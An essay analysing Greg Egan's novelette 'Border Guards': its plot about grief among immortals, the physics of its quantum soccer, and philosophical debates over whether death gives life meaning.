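# Greg Egan's "Border Guards": death, grief and meaning among immortals

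## What happens in "Border Guards", and what kind of world is it set in?

Greg Egan's "Border Guards" is a science fiction novelette about people who cannot die against their will and one woman among them who remembers a time when everyone had to die. Egan, an Australian born in Perth in 1961, studied mathematics and worked as a computer programmer before he began making his living from fiction in 1992. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Egan, Greg* ranks him and Ted Chiang as perhaps the most rigorous speculative writers in the field.

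Egan's "Border Guards" (1999) is set more than seven thousand years from now, in a city named after the mathematician Emmy Noether. Its people are recognisably human. They cook for each other, fall in love, raise children and spend most of the week studying. Two inventions separate them from us: a machine that replaces the brain and a way of making new universes to live in.

### The jewel

The machine sits in the skull and runs the mind in place of the brain. Its proper name is the Ndoli Device, after its Nigerian inventor, but everyone calls it the jewel.

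Egan had already built two stories on this device. "Learning to Be Me", printed in the British magazine *Interzone* in July 1990, describes in detail how the early model, the jewel, works. The jewel gets the same input from the senses and the bloodstream as the brain does, and works out its own responses. A second device, the teacher, monitors certain critical neurons through fine gold threads in the brain. Whenever the jewel's response differs from the brain's, the teacher makes small changes to the jewel until the two agree. For some thirty years the jewel controls nothing. Then, in a procedure called "the switch", surgeons connect the jewel to the body, turn off the teacher, compare the jewel's outgoing signals with the brain's for a week, and discard the brain.

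The narrator of that story dreads the switch because he cannot tell whether the person who wakes up afterwards will be him. Two months before his operation, the teacher breaks down. His body starts to act without him, and he works out that he has been the jewel all along. He survives the operation, probably because the hospital prefers to hush up the mismatch. The surgeons dispose of the brain, and the man whose mind was in it dies. In Egan's "Closer" (1992), the switch is routine at eighteen, and the law identifies a person by the jewel's serial number. The central couple pay a researcher to give them identical minds for eight hours, and afterwards find that they know each other too well to stay together.

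By the time of "Border Guards", the worry that drives the 1990 story has gone. Margit, an old woman in the later story, recalls that almost everyone was nervous at first, when the jewel had to take control of the body at one chosen moment. Engineers took another fifty years to make a jewel that replaces the brain neuron by neuron throughout adolescence. This leaves no spare brain to discard and removes the single moment that people dreaded. Nobody in Noether seems to think about it.

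Even with the jewel, the people of Noether have bodies that get thirsty and ache after a game. But they can repair or replace damaged flesh, and anyone who is harmed can shut off their senses, so no one can inflict physical pain on anyone else. If something destroyed the jewel itself, its owner would still have backups in other universes. Killing a person against their will is possible in theory, but it would be about as hard as destroying a galaxy. People can also adjust their moods. Some limit how low their spirits can fall, though Jamil, the central character, has chosen not to.

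One kind of death is still within reach, or was when the jewel was young. A person could erase a jewel from the inside.

### The New Territories

Once people stopped dying, they needed more room. Margit says that Earth could, with care, support forty billion people, and that the easiest way to fit in the rest was virtual reality, since a jewel without a body needs only a fraction of the space and energy. The prospect did not horrify her, but most people did not want it the way they wanted freedom from death. So she and her friend Grace studied gravity and the physics of the vacuum instead, and found a way to make more physical space.

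The result is the New Territories, a branching chain of artificial universes that starts from a point a few light-hours from Earth. Egan does not explain how anyone makes one. Messages pass between them almost instantly, and a traveller can cross the whole chain in weeks, while the stars of the original universe remain forbiddingly far apart. Ten quadrillion people (10^16) are alive in the story, more than a million times today's population of Earth. Earth still exists, and Jamil has visited it as a tourist, but it takes no migrants.

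Noether stands on a planet called Laplace, in a universe only 100,000 kilometres wide. This universe has the shape of a 3-torus, which means that a traveller who sets out straight along any of three directions comes back to the start from the opposite side. Light does the same, so someone in Noether who looks straight up sees the far side of Laplace across the width of the universe, though it lies only some 12,000 kilometres away through the ground. Other lines of sight reach Laplace at other angles, so the sky holds a lattice of images of the planet, none of which ever shows the viewer's own city. At night the brightest images light the streets.

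The story takes place in a physical world, among people with solid bodies, though it can look like a simulation. The city answers unspoken questions and can paint pictures across a person's field of view, and Jamil at one point makes the hairs on his arm blossom into violet flowers. People can do these things because they have jewels and very good technology. It matters to the plot that the place is physical, because Margit and Grace gave it to the world.

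### The story

Jamil is more than a thousand years old and has had at least ninety-eight children. The story opens four days after he ends seven years of seclusion. Egan gives no cause for it. His synopsis mentions only Jamil's "emergence from sadness", and Jamil himself thinks of such spells as stretches of "meaningless sombreness". Bereavement seems to be ruled out, since according to the synopsis nobody in the city has ever faced the death of another human being. Margit is the character who has been mourning for a long time.

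Walking home one afternoon, Jamil comes across a match of quantum soccer, a game in which the "ball" is a wave of probability spread over the whole field and a team scores by gathering more than half of it into the goal. One side is a player short, so he joins in, playing against a woman he has never seen before. She has let the city publish her name, Margit, and nothing else. Jamil's team narrowly fails to score, getting 49.8 per cent of the wave into the goal. Fifty seconds later Margit's team scores at the other end with 50.1 per cent, and Jamil's side goes on to lose three nil.

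Afterwards, as always, the players go down to the river to swim and Margit goes home. She arrived in Noether at the end of the previous year and grew a house on the southern outskirts. Nobody knows where she came from or what she studies. Chusok, a friend of Jamil's for ninety-six years, invites everyone to dinner that night. Jamil does not feel ready for company and says he'll come next time.

Jamil wakes before dawn to the smell of wood smoke. Chusok has burnt his house down and left Noether, as people there do when they move on. They drop hints to their friends, but by custom they tell no one outright, and the dinner was Chusok's goodbye. As Jamil crouches in the garden, crying, Margit appears beside him. He tries to explain who Chusok was. "Boo hoo. Poor baby," she replies. "You'll never see your friend again." When he says that Chusok has left a hole in him that nothing will fill, she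 says he must be an emotional Swiss cheese.

After the next match, a five-nil defeat, Jamil comes home past midnight and finds Margit on his doorstep with white flowers for Chusok's house. She apologises for being cruel, and says that she wishes she had known his friend and that she can no longer bear her loneliness. They spend the night together, and in the early hours Jamil finds her on the kitchen floor, curled around a table leg and wailing. He assumes she has lost someone the way he lost Chusok, and asks who comfort won't bring back. She answers that it won't bring back the dead.

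Margit is 7,594 years old. Jamil wraps her in blankets and feeds her tomatoes and rice while she tells him the rest of her story, and almost every guess he makes about it is wrong. She and her best friend, Grace, were mathematics students in the middle of the twenty-first century. When they were both twenty-two, a man kidnapped them and held them in his basement for six months, raping and torturing them. He had already killed seven women, whose bodies were buried where the two friends slept, and he showed them the bodies so they would know how they were going to end. Jamil, to whom all of this is equally ancient, asks whether it was the Holocaust. Margit and Grace dug their way out while the man was in hospital, after someone stabbed him in a bar brawl.

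In the basement they had resolved that if they lived, they would make what he had done impossible. They floundered for a while. They were mathematicians, not neurologists, and had no part in inventing the jewel, but they contributed the New Territories. Jamil knows the names on the founding paper, M. Osvát and G. Füst, but has never known anything more about them. He kneels to embrace Margit, and she tells him to get up because it makes her feel old.

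Grace and Margit had always laughed at the people they called tragedians, who held that life would lose its worth without death and struggle. When the work was finished, Margit says, Grace decided that she was a tragedian after all, and that everything that remained was trivial. One night she killed herself by climbing into the furnace in the basement of her building. Her jewel survived the fire, but she had already erased it. Margit does not mention any backup, and Egan leaves open whether people had them by then.

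Margit had also lost her parents, her brother and friends. Everyone else her age had lost people too, and for a long time she lived among them in enclaves where people remembered the old days. She was married for two hundred years to a man who wrote a play called *We Who Have Known the Dead*, and she is scathing about it. She thinks she would have followed Grace if she had stayed much longer. Fewer than one in a million people alive now have lost someone to death, but the population is so large that this could still be several billion people.

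So Margit left the enclaves to live among people like Jamil, who do not understand death, and vowed not to bring the past with her. The title comes from her description of herself as a guard on the border between two worlds, who must keep the knowledge of death from crossing. The border is figurative, and she appointed herself to guard it. This role also explains her solitude, since any friend might ask about her life. She regrets having told Jamil and intends to regain the strength to keep silent.

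Jamil goes back to his mathematics and his friends. In the sixth game after that night, his team scores against Margit for the first time, but loses three to one. He lies awake thinking about what he owes her. She never swore him to secrecy, but he knows she trusts him. Eight weeks after the confession, he finds himself alone with Penina, another player, and tells her that Margit lost someone, and not in the way they lost Chusok. Then he tells the others one at a time. He most dreads telling Ezequiel, a boisterous man whom he thinks of almost as a child. Ezequiel weeps and says he had guessed she might have seen the bad times, but never found a way to ask.

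At the next match Margit scores her best goal yet, 55.9 per cent. Ezequiel lifts her onto his shoulders, Jamil joins him to make a seat of their arms, and the players of both teams carry her towards the river in the middle of the game. Penina tells her that they want to hear about her whole life. Margit calls them parasites, shouts that she has won their game for them, and asks what more they want. "We want to be your border guards," Ezequiel says. The other players speak in turn while Jamil stares at the ground, certain that he has humiliated her and driven her into a new exile. He asks her what she wants. She asks them to put her down, and when they do, she says that she wants to go to the river with them: "I'm seven thousand years old, and I want to learn to swim."

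### Publication and reception

"Border Guards" appeared in *Interzone* 148 (October 1999), on pages 6 to 16 according to AustLit. Gardner Dozois reprinted it in *The Year's Best Science Fiction* and David Hartwell in *Year's Best SF 5*, the two main American annuals for that year. According to Author Wars, it won best novelette in the 2000 Locus Poll, in which readers of the trade magazine *Locus* vote, and was nominated for a Hugo in the same category. Dozois also included it in *Supermen* (2002), an anthology of posthuman futures, and it was reprinted in *The Locus Awards* (2004) and *Beyond Singularity* (2005). It has been translated into Japanese, Italian, Dutch, Polish, French and Chinese.

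"Border Guards" appeared a year after Egan's 1998 collection *Luminous*, and no English-language collection of his own work included it until 2009, when it was in both *Crystal Nights and Other Stories* in the United States and *Oceanic* in Britain. The retrospective *The Best of Greg Egan* (2019) includes "Learning to Be Me" and "Closer", but Egan's publication history for "Border Guards" does not list that book.

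Critics have written little about "Border Guards", though it won an award. The first book-length study of Egan, by the physicist and critic Karen Burnham, was published by the University of Illinois Press in 2014. Of the jewel stories, Burnham singles out "Learning to Be Me" as among his most important, in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's article on that story. Burnham reads it as a story about identity and whether a person can keep it while becoming an immortal digital mind. In the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Karen Burnham* (2021), readers asked about favourites and work that deserves to be better known. Burnham named the novels *Schild's Ladder* and *Diaspora* and the stories "Glory" and "The Planck Dive", but did not mention "Border Guards". Asked how Egan makes posthumans sympathetic, Burnham pointed to domestic detail, such as whom they live with and how they bring up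 children, which also fits "Border Guards" well.

Reviewers of the collections had other favourites too. In its review of *Crystal Nights and Other Stories*, Publishers Weekly comments on five of the nine stories, but not "Border Guards", and finds Egan heavy-handed at times. The blurb on Risingshadow's page for the collection describes "Border Guards" in one line, as a story that "reflects on the painful history of a tranquil utopia". Readers have mostly left ratings. The story averages 3.70 on Margins, and on Worlds Without End six members have marked it as read and one has rated it.

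## How does quantum soccer work, and why is it in the story?

Egan worked out the rules of quantum soccer in enough detail to make a version that readers can play in a web browser, *Quantum Soccer* (1999). Its mathematical notes give the equations. In the story, two teams of eleven run about on grass without kicking anything. The ball is a single hypothetical quantum particle that cannot leave the field, and the city displays it across the players' vision as coloured light.

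### The ball

A quantum particle has a wave function, a wave whose squared height at each place gives the probability of finding the particle there. The particle has no definite position until someone measures it. Egan's field is 100 metres long and 50 metres wide, with an infinitely high energy barrier all round, so the wave bounces off the edges and cannot leak out.

Only certain patterns fit inside such a barrier, just as a guitar string can vibrate only in a whole number of half-wavelengths. Each pattern is a mode. Egan labels a mode by *n*, the number of half-wavelengths along the length of the field, and *p*, the number across the width. If *x* is the distance along the field from one corner and *y* the distance across it, the shape of the mode is

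sin(*n*π*x*/100) × sin(*p*π*y*/50)

and its frequency is (*n*² + 4*p*²)/100 hertz, or cycles per second. The 4 is there because the field is half as wide as it is long. Egan chose the particle's mass and the value of Planck's constant to make interesting things happen over metres and seconds. No real ball would behave like this.

Any wave on the field is a mixture of modes, and the amount of each mode is its amplitude. In the story, Jamil looks after twelve modes with frequencies between 1,000 and 1,250 millihertz (thousandths of a hertz), and the formula also gives twelve in that range.

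A single mode covers the whole field, so to get more than half the probability into a goal, the players need many modes that reinforce each other there and cancel out elsewhere. The modes run at different frequencies, so they line up only for a moment, and between those moments the wave moves around the field.

Modes with an even *p* are little help. The goals are in the middle of the two ends, so the line that joins them runs along *y* = 25, where the second factor in the formula is sin(*p*π/2). This is 1 or –1 when *p* is odd and zero when *p* is even, so a mode with an even *p* is flat along the centre-line, where a team wants its peak. The players say that such modes have bad parity, and three of Jamil's twelve have it. One is "two-ten", which means *p* = 2 and *n* = 10 because the players give the width first. Its frequency is (100 + 16)/100 = 1.16 hertz, which matches the 1,160 millihertz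 in the story.

The formula also explains why a team that just misses has to worry about the next fifty seconds. In that time a mode goes through (*n*² + 4*p*²)/2 cycles. The *p* part is always a whole number of cycles, so it makes no difference. The *n* part is a whole number when *n* is even, but leaves half a cycle over when *n* is odd, so after fifty seconds the odd-*n* modes are upside down and the even-*n* modes are back as they were. Swapping the two ends of the field would instead turn the even-*n* modes upside down and leave the odd-*n* modes unchanged, because the odd-*n* modes are symmetrical about the halfway line. The two operations therefore give the same wave apart from an overall change of sign, which disappears when the wave is squared to get the probability. So if nobody interferes, the probability after fifty seconds is the mirror image of what it was, and a peak in one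 goal reappears in the other. After a hundred seconds it returns to the first goal. Unlike a wave in water, it loses no sharpness to friction on the way.

### Running

The players change the wave by running. Each player is a small bump in the field's energy that slightly repels the ball. A player who stands still has no lasting effect, because an opposite push later undoes each push on the wave. Running takes the player across the peaks and troughs of the modes, and the push rises and falls at a rate that depends on the player's speed and direction. If that rate matches the difference in frequency between two modes, the pushes add up, and amplitude moves from one mode to the other. In the story, Egan compares this to standing between two children on swings and speeding one up while slowing the other down.

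In his notes, Egan gives the condition for this as his equation (8). A player who runs at *v*x metres per second along the field and *v*y across it links the mode (*n*, *p*) to the mode (*k*, *l*) when

(*k*² – *n*²) + 4(*l*² – *p*²) = ±[(*k* ± *n*)*v*x/2 ± (*l* ± *p*)*v*y]

The left side is a hundred times the difference between the two frequencies, and the right side is a hundred times the rate of the player's push. Each sign can be plus or minus, and one working combination is enough.

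Early in the first match Chusok is filling two-ten with amplitude he wants to get rid of, and calls on Jamil to take it away. Jamil knows he can drain it into three modes with good parity, three-ten, five-two and five-six, in a single action. Egan does not tell us how fast he runs, but we can use the equation to look for a run that would do it. Four metres per second in each direction works. With *v*x = *v*y = 4, the right side becomes ±[2(*k* ± *n*) ± 4(*l* ± *p*)], and starting from *n* = 10 and *p* = 2 gives:

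| To mode | *k*, *l* | Frequency | Left side | A right side that matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three-ten | 10, 3 | 1.36 Hz | 0 + 20 = 20 | 2(10 – 10) + 4(3 + 2) = 20 |
| five-two | 2, 5 | 1.04 Hz | –96 + 84 = –12 | –[2(2 + 10) – 4(5 – 2)] = –12 |
| five-six | 6, 5 | 1.36 Hz | –64 + 84 = 20 | 2(6 + 10) – 4(5 – 2) = 20 |

So Jamil's claim holds up. He would be running diagonally at about 5.7 metres per second, a hard run but not a sprint, and would reach the edge of the field in at most twelve and a half seconds. Two of the three modes, at 1.36 hertz, are above his own range, so he would be passing amplitude to a teammate.

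The equation determines only which modes the run links. How much amplitude flows, and in which direction, also depends on where the modes are in their cycles, so the players need good timing. The run also links two-ten to modes that Jamil has no use for, such as two-eight, which has bad parity too. This becomes a problem for him later in the match, when every move that would help him also sets off many others.

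### Rivals with one wave

Because the field is symmetrical, a wave that can score at one end can score at the other. Both teams therefore want the same mixture of modes, and they build it together for much of the match. They find out which side will have the first chance only as the wave takes shape. That side then tries to sharpen the wave. The other side tries to spoil it, but not too badly, because they will want it in good condition for their own chance fifty seconds later. The rules also allow a player to stand about while the opposition builds the wave, but people in Noether think this shameful, and it is risky because the opposition may build a wave that the idle player cannot use.

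Margit wins the first goal by judging this better than anyone else. She blocks Jamil's runs until it is too late for him to score, then stops. He thinks a teammate has distracted her and keeps improving the wave. It falls just short and is now a little better for her side. As the wave crosses the field, Jamil tries to blunt it by filling four-six, another mode with bad parity. Margit drains most of four-six into a mode with nine peaks across the width. By the formula, that mode has a frequency of at least 3.25 hertz, more than three times that of four-six, and nobody had thought to watch for a frequency so high.

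The game in the story depends on skill and not on luck, which is odd for a game about quantum mechanics. The umpire reads out the probability and never checks where the ball is. Egan's online version lets players choose a different rule, under which the program measures every fifty seconds whether the ball is in the left goal, the right goal or neither. Under that rule, 49.8 per cent for Jamil's side and 50.1 per cent for Margit's would be almost equally good. In the story, that difference of 0.3 percentage points decides the goal.

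When the goal goes in, Jamil drops to his knees laughing. Egan writes that "he cared, and he didn't". Jamil couldn't enjoy the game if he were indifferent to it or if he brooded over every result. The match also brings back memories. In mid-run he remembers another city, centuries ago, where he played in one team for forty years alongside his ninety-eighth child, Hashim, and Hashim's granddaughter Laila. The smell of the grass and the shouting "resonated with every other moment he'd spent the same way". Egan chose this passage to head his own synopsis. After the match Jamil feels "back in phase", and means to enjoy it for as long as it lasts. The image comes from the game, in which the modes line up for an instant, drift apart and line up again.

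### A utopia of games

During the match, Jamil reflects that a bystander might see only people reduced to "grunting cogs in a pointless machine". He answers that these are his friends, and he is back among them. The philosopher Bernard Suits addressed a similar suspicion in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue in which the Grasshopper of Aesop's fable defends a life of play against a life of work. Egan does not mention Suits, but Suits asked what people would do in a world much like Noether.

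Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wants a ball in a hole could carry it there, but accepts a rule against that because otherwise there would be no golf. Quantum soccer fits this definition well. The players want most of a wave in one place and may use only their legs to get it there, although the umpire, who can freeze the wave at will, could presumably just move it there.

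Jamil's mixed feelings fit too. Suits called people who keep to the rules but do not try to win "triflers", as The Marginalian recounts in *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude” Essential for Playing* (2026). So a player has to want the goal, even if it is worth nothing outside the game. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), gives the example of Pete Rose, a baseball player with a reputation for doing almost anything to win. Near the end of a World Series game in 1975, Rose told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. Rose's team lost, and afterwards he said much the same to his manager.

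Suits went on to imagine a society in which machines do all the work in response to people's thoughts, and people have settled their conflicts and learned everything there is to know. He concluded that they would have only games left to play, and that a life of games is the ideal of existence. He expected these games to be far more subtle than ours. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, objects that we cannot know what such games would be like, and so have no good reason to accept that playing them would be the best life. Egan at least tries to describe one in quantum soccer, though the players in Noether use what they regard as its oldest and simplest rules.

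But the Grasshopper also has a darker vision, in which people who found out that their lives were only games might decide that those lives were worth nothing. He pictures them "vanishing on the spot, as though they had never been" (quoted in Research Outreach's 2020 profile of Deborah Vossen, who studies Suits). Or they might hide the truth from themselves and go on believing that their work is necessary. Suits also wrote about the let-down that scientists and philosophers feel after solving a great problem. He called it the Alexandrian condition, after Alexander the Great with no worlds left to conquer.

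This sounds very much like Grace's despair after she and Margit had made the New Territories. Yorke thinks Suits's utopia makes most sense in two stages: an early one, when people brought up on work may despair, and a later, settled one, when they have learned to find meaning in games. That would put Grace in the early stage, since she had spent her life working towards the new world, and Jamil in the later one, since he was born in it.

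Hurka's argument suggests that Grace could be partly right. He argues that difficult activities are good in themselves, and that it is also good to love them for their difficulty, so a hard game has value even though its goal is trivial. But he thinks an equally difficult activity is better if it also frees a nation or cures a disease, and a perfect world offers no chance to do that. On this view Grace could reasonably believe that she would never again do anything as important, but it does not follow that whatever was left was worthless.

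In *The Grasshopper's Error*, Kolers (2015) makes the stronger claim that the best life is one played as a game, and argues against both Hurka and the Grasshopper's worry. The people of Noether do not need to accept that claim, because they spend most of their time on other things.

### Study without discovery

Jamil spends five days out of seven on mathematics. He studies the representations of Lie groups, which are roughly the ways a continuous set of symmetries can act as rotations of an abstract space. Most of physics rests on this subject, and each kind of subatomic particle corresponds to one such representation. All of this is ancient knowledge by Jamil's time. He would have loved to be the first to find something, but so many people are alive that most have no hope of that. He has long since accepted being "a student, not a discoverer", and he values understanding for its own sake.

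Hurka's account gives a reason to agree with him. Hurka counts knowledge as a good alongside achievement, and thinks it is worth more when general principles explain particular facts. He illustrates this by giving each piece of knowledge one point, plus another for every piece it helps to explain. Seven unconnected facts score seven, but seven pieces arranged in a pyramid, with one principle that explains two others, each of which explains two facts, score seventeen. The score doesn't depend on who found the principle first, so a theory that ties every kind of particle to one group of symmetries would score very high, even for someone who learned it from a library thousands of years after its discovery.

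This kind of study isn't a game in Suits's sense either, because a game player accepts unnecessary obstacles and these students are trying to remove them. Jamil and his fellow students on other worlds write new explanations of old results, trying to make them easier to understand without losing depth. Suits left little room for such work when he supposed that his utopians had already acquired all knowledge. But Yorke quotes a later, unpublished remark in which Suits denied that his utopia "requires individual omniscience". If so, a society could know everything and its members would still have to learn it, as Jamil does during his week of study.

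## Does death give life its meaning?

Jamil has no deadline for his mathematics or for anything else. Many thoughtful people have believed that such a life would lose its point, and Margit remembers when they were common. She tells Jamil that some of them opposed immortality in principle, whatever the technology. When he laughs and asks why, she scornfully runs together four arguments in reply. Some are better than others, and they should be tested against stronger opponents than the ones she chooses.

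### Consolation

Margit first explains why people praised death. Every culture had to live with it, she says, and put enormous effort into coming to terms with it. Most religions pretended that death was something else, and secular philosophers persuaded themselves that it was for the best. She calls this the naturalistic fallacy, meaning the inference from how things are to how they should be. Writers also wrote "smug puritanical fables" about immortals who beg to die.

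Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who favours life extension, made the same charge in an essay of about 2007. He suggests that if everyone were hit on the head with a baseball bat once a week, philosophers would soon claim that it toughens us and makes the other days sweeter, but nobody who wasn't already being hit would volunteer for it. He also shows that we could praise immortality just as easily. A woman once told him that she says kind things to people right away because she might never see them again, but an immortal could do the same because she is sure to meet everyone again.

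All this explains why people would think well of death whether or not they were right, so it doesn't show that they were wrong. A man who can't afford a car may console himself with the thought that walking is healthy, and he would be right. There is also a motive for the opposite view, since nearly everyone fears death and so has a reason to want to believe that more life would be better. Margit can fairly say that the long tradition of praising death is weak evidence, because people would have built it up either way.

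Her diagnosis doesn't fit some of her opponents, who don't sound as if they are cheering themselves up. The physician and ethicist Leon Kass argues in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001) that mortality is a blessing, even though he loves life and wishes still more strongly that no one else he loves should die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that we need death to value anything. But he also thinks we are right to fear it and, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds his own conclusion "strange and unsettling".

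### Travelling and arriving

Other critics accepted that suffering and death were bad, but mourned the loss of the struggle against them. They said there would never be another Gandhi or Mandela. Margit agrees that this is "a kind of loss", but she answers that fighting for something can't be noble unless getting it is noble too, and that if it's better to travel than to arrive, nobody should set out.

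The first half of this is right about the causes people fight for. A doctor who fights cholera wants to eliminate it, and it would be monstrous of her to hope some remained for the next generation of doctors. Mandela likewise wanted his people to win their struggle for freedom. In *Does Death Give Meaning to Life?*, Trisel (2015) finds Mandela's motivation in his trial speech, where he said he had hoped to serve his people and contribute to that struggle.

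The second half is wrong as a general rule, though. People who go for a walk usually end up where they started, and they turn down lifts because they want to walk. The players Suits described take up a goal to have something to pursue, and nobody in Noether wants half a wave in a goal for its own sake. For them travelling is better than arriving, which is why they set out. Margit's maxim holds where people want the goal for itself and somebody suffers until they reach it. A tragedian could regret the end of oppression only by treating other people's misery as an obstacle in a game.

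Kass has a more careful version. He thinks that nobility consists in spending our limited time, or risking our lives, for something higher than survival, and that a person with endless time and nothing at risk cannot do either. He concludes that "the immortals cannot be noble," but he doesn't ask anyone to preserve suffering for the sake of heroes. His example is Odysseus, whom the nymph Calypso offers immortality on an island without hardship. Odysseus chooses the sea, which may kill him, and a wife who will grow old.

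Trisel thinks Kass is partly right. An immortal soldier who dives on a grenade still risks terrible injury, so he is still brave. But he gives up less than a mortal would, and he saves his comrades only from injury. In Noether, where people can switch off pain and replace damaged flesh, he would give up almost nothing.

Egan's own reply comes through a repeated phrase. Margit mocks the philosophers who thought that we need death and suffering "to put steel into our souls". Weeks later, Jamil reflects that Ezequiel, who has never known anyone who died, has more steel in his soul than any of them. Ezequiel earns this by hearing Margit's story without flinching, which takes a kind of courage, though not the kind Kass has in mind. Margit and Kass agree that the supreme sacrifice would vanish from a world like Noether, but Margit thinks it's worth accepting that loss.

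### Source or condition?

Margit's best argument against the tragedians is that a death is terrible because of the value of the life it ends. If the life had been worth nothing, its ending wouldn't matter. So the life must already have value, and that value can't come from death. Trisel's example of a man who does nothing all his life but twiddle his thumbs supports this. The man's life is meaningless, and dying doesn't give it meaning.

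But something can be necessary for valuing a thing without being what makes it valuable. We need light to admire a painting, but the light doesn't make the painting good. Scheffler gives finitude this sort of role. John Danaher's step-by-step account of the argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) starts with the claim that our idea of a successful life depends on its having stages that come to an end. Scheffler also thinks that health and safety mean something only to beings who know illness and danger, and that humans always make decisions under a limit on time. Love, work, humour and the rest are values for us, he writes, "because of their role in our finite and bounded lives".

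One reply, which Greene (2017) quotes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny in *Value in Very Long Lives*, is that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning to do things, with hardly any idea that they will die. Scheffler could answer that children pick up their values from adults who know they will die. Greene also replies that immortals might be impatient. A woman who gives no weight to anything more than a thousand years away will choose much as she would if she expected to live for a thousand years. Philosophers often call such impatience irrational. Greene answers that perfectly patient immortals have a worse problem, since they can always find a reason to put off a treat a little longer, and so may never have it.

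The story supplies a simpler answer, which is that opportunities can run out even when lives don't. When Chusok invites Jamil to dinner, Jamil doesn't feel ready for company and promises to come next time, but he never gets another chance. Although he is immortal, he has made a choice that he can't take back. He also knows about risk and loss, if not about illness. The argument about the stages of life is harder to answer. Jamil has had a childhood, but his adult life has no natural stages, only the breaks that he and his friends make by moving on.

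Kass thinks that without a deadline most of us would never take life seriously. He allows two exceptions, which he thinks are rare: the desire to understand may need no outside spur, and the best friendships may be able to keep growing forever. Egan's story, published two years before Kass made this argument, describes a life based on both exceptions, since Jamil spends his week on mathematics and friends. Kass and Egan still differ on how many people could live like that. Kass also calls the wish never to die hostile in principle to children, who come to take our place. Jamil has had at least ninety-eight children, and the New Territories have enough room that he doesn't need to die to make way for them.

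Trisel concludes that a meaningful life doesn't require thoughts of death, though finitude can add meaning for some people. Einstein, for example, said that only a longing to understand nature had moved him. Trisel also cites early psychological evidence that reminders of death turn people away from money and fame and towards their friends and the good of others. A mortal who leaves lasting work behind has also overcome an obstacle that an immortal never faces. Margit could accept most of this, because even if a reminder of death gets someone to visit an old friend, the friendship was already worth something.

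Margit would have more trouble with Waghorn (2024), although he also denies that death gives life its meaning. *Death Prevents Our Lives from Being Meaningful* argues that if a loving relationship adds meaning for as long as it lasts, one that death cuts short adds only a negligible amount compared with what it could have added. Waghorn concludes that no life that ends in death is meaningful on balance. But Margit believes that the best parts of mortal lives were not trivial, and she needs to believe it, because otherwise death would have taken little from the people she mourns. Waghorn's standard also raises a problem for Jamil, because his thousand years are as negligible as eighty when compared with eternity.

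### Would they get bored?

For her last argument, Margit points to the people of Noether. They have the tranquillity, beauty and happiness that made the old sacrifices worthwhile, and she asks, in effect, what is missing.

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known reason to doubt that it could last. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek, in which Elina Makropulos's father gives her an elixir that adds three hundred years to her life. By the age of 342 she is bored, indifferent and cold, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thinks everyone would eventually end up in the same state.

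Williams starts from what gives us a reason to go on living. We have some desires only on the assumption that we will live. A man with a bad tooth wants a dentist to fill it if he is going to live, but the filling isn't his reason for living. Other desires, such as wanting to bring up a child or finish a book, do give him a reason to stay alive. Williams calls these categorical desires.

Williams says an endless life can appeal to someone only if the person living it is still them and the life serves the aims for which they now want to survive. But a person's character makes them want some kinds of experience more than others, and only a limited range suits any one character. If they keep the same character, they will eventually have had all of those experiences and get bored. They might avoid boredom by changing character, or by living a string of lives with no memory of the earlier ones,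 but then the later life would no longer serve anything the earlier person wanted.

Jamil is about three times Elina's age, so he is a fair test case. He seldom feels the length of his life. His past comes back in brief moments, such as the one on the playing field, and when he tries to recall it, he never gets the full sense of its scale. It is not obvious that this is enough to make him one person. According to the simplest memory theory, he is the same person as anyone whose experiences he can remember. Greene explains the usual difficulty with this theory, which is that a man of a thousand might remember being six hundred, and at six hundred might have remembered being two hundred, but at a thousand have forgotten it. He would then both be and not be the man of two hundred. Some philosophers reply that a chain of overlapping memories is enough. David Lewis accepted that a figure like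 the biblical Methuselah might be many overlapping people.

Jamil doesn't need either solution, because he can still remember his youth. As he tries to comfort Margit, he thinks of his first daughter, Aminata, who came to him heartbroken when she was six and he was twenty-four. He wonders where she is now. He has loved her for a thousand years, so whatever else has changed, he still has something he would have wanted to live for at twenty-four.

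The other half of the dilemma is boredom. The American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered Williams in a 1994 paper that the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises. He argued that some pleasures exhaust themselves, but others are repeatable as long as we space them out. Jamil makes the same point in "Border Guards" when Margit asks whether he ever gets tired of sex. He asks whether she ever gets tired of breathing, and she says she can go a long time without thinking about it. Then one day, he says, you fill your lungs and "it's still as sweet as ever".

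A defender of Williams will say that nobody lives in order to breathe, and that pleasures are not projects. In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Fischer replies that he sees no reason why an interest in physics should run out if he breaks it up with walks, dinners and the piano, much as a farmer rotates crops. Even if all his projects did run out, he would still choose to live, just as a passenger may be very bored on a long flight and still not want the plane to explode. This is persuasive about mild boredom, but Elina's sounds much worse.

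Greene relies on forgetting instead. A meal in a favourite restaurant seems fresh to a diner who can't remember the last one, so if memories fade faster than experiences repeat, even an infinite life need never feel repetitive. Greene suggests leaving a few hundred years between close repetitions. Jamil's case is different, and I think more interesting, because remembering earlier matches makes him enjoy this one more. If memory can deepen a pleasure, repetition is less certain to lead to boredom than Williams supposed.

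But Jamil has just spent seven years "dead to the world", which does sound like Elina. Unlike her, he recovers, and Williams's argument requires a permanent loss of desire. Jamil could also prevent the next spell by building a partition in his mind, below which his mood could never fall. Greene defends such measures. We don't think that someone who takes medication for depression becomes a different person, so a critic would have to show that boredom is essential to remaining the same person, which seems hopeless. One can still ask whether someone who needs a device to stay interested has anything left worth being interested in.

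The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's claim. A few people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living for ever, but none of us has good reason to bet on being one of them. How much this matters depends on whether an immortal can choose to die. Fischer borrows a thought experiment from Thomas Nagel, in which you choose every Monday between another week of life and a painless death. Fischer says he would always choose the week, and that this amounts to choosing to live for ever. The two choices aren't quite the same, because someone who chooses a week at a time can stop, which makes the bet safe. Egan doesn't tell us whether Jamil, with backups in several universes, could still choose to die.

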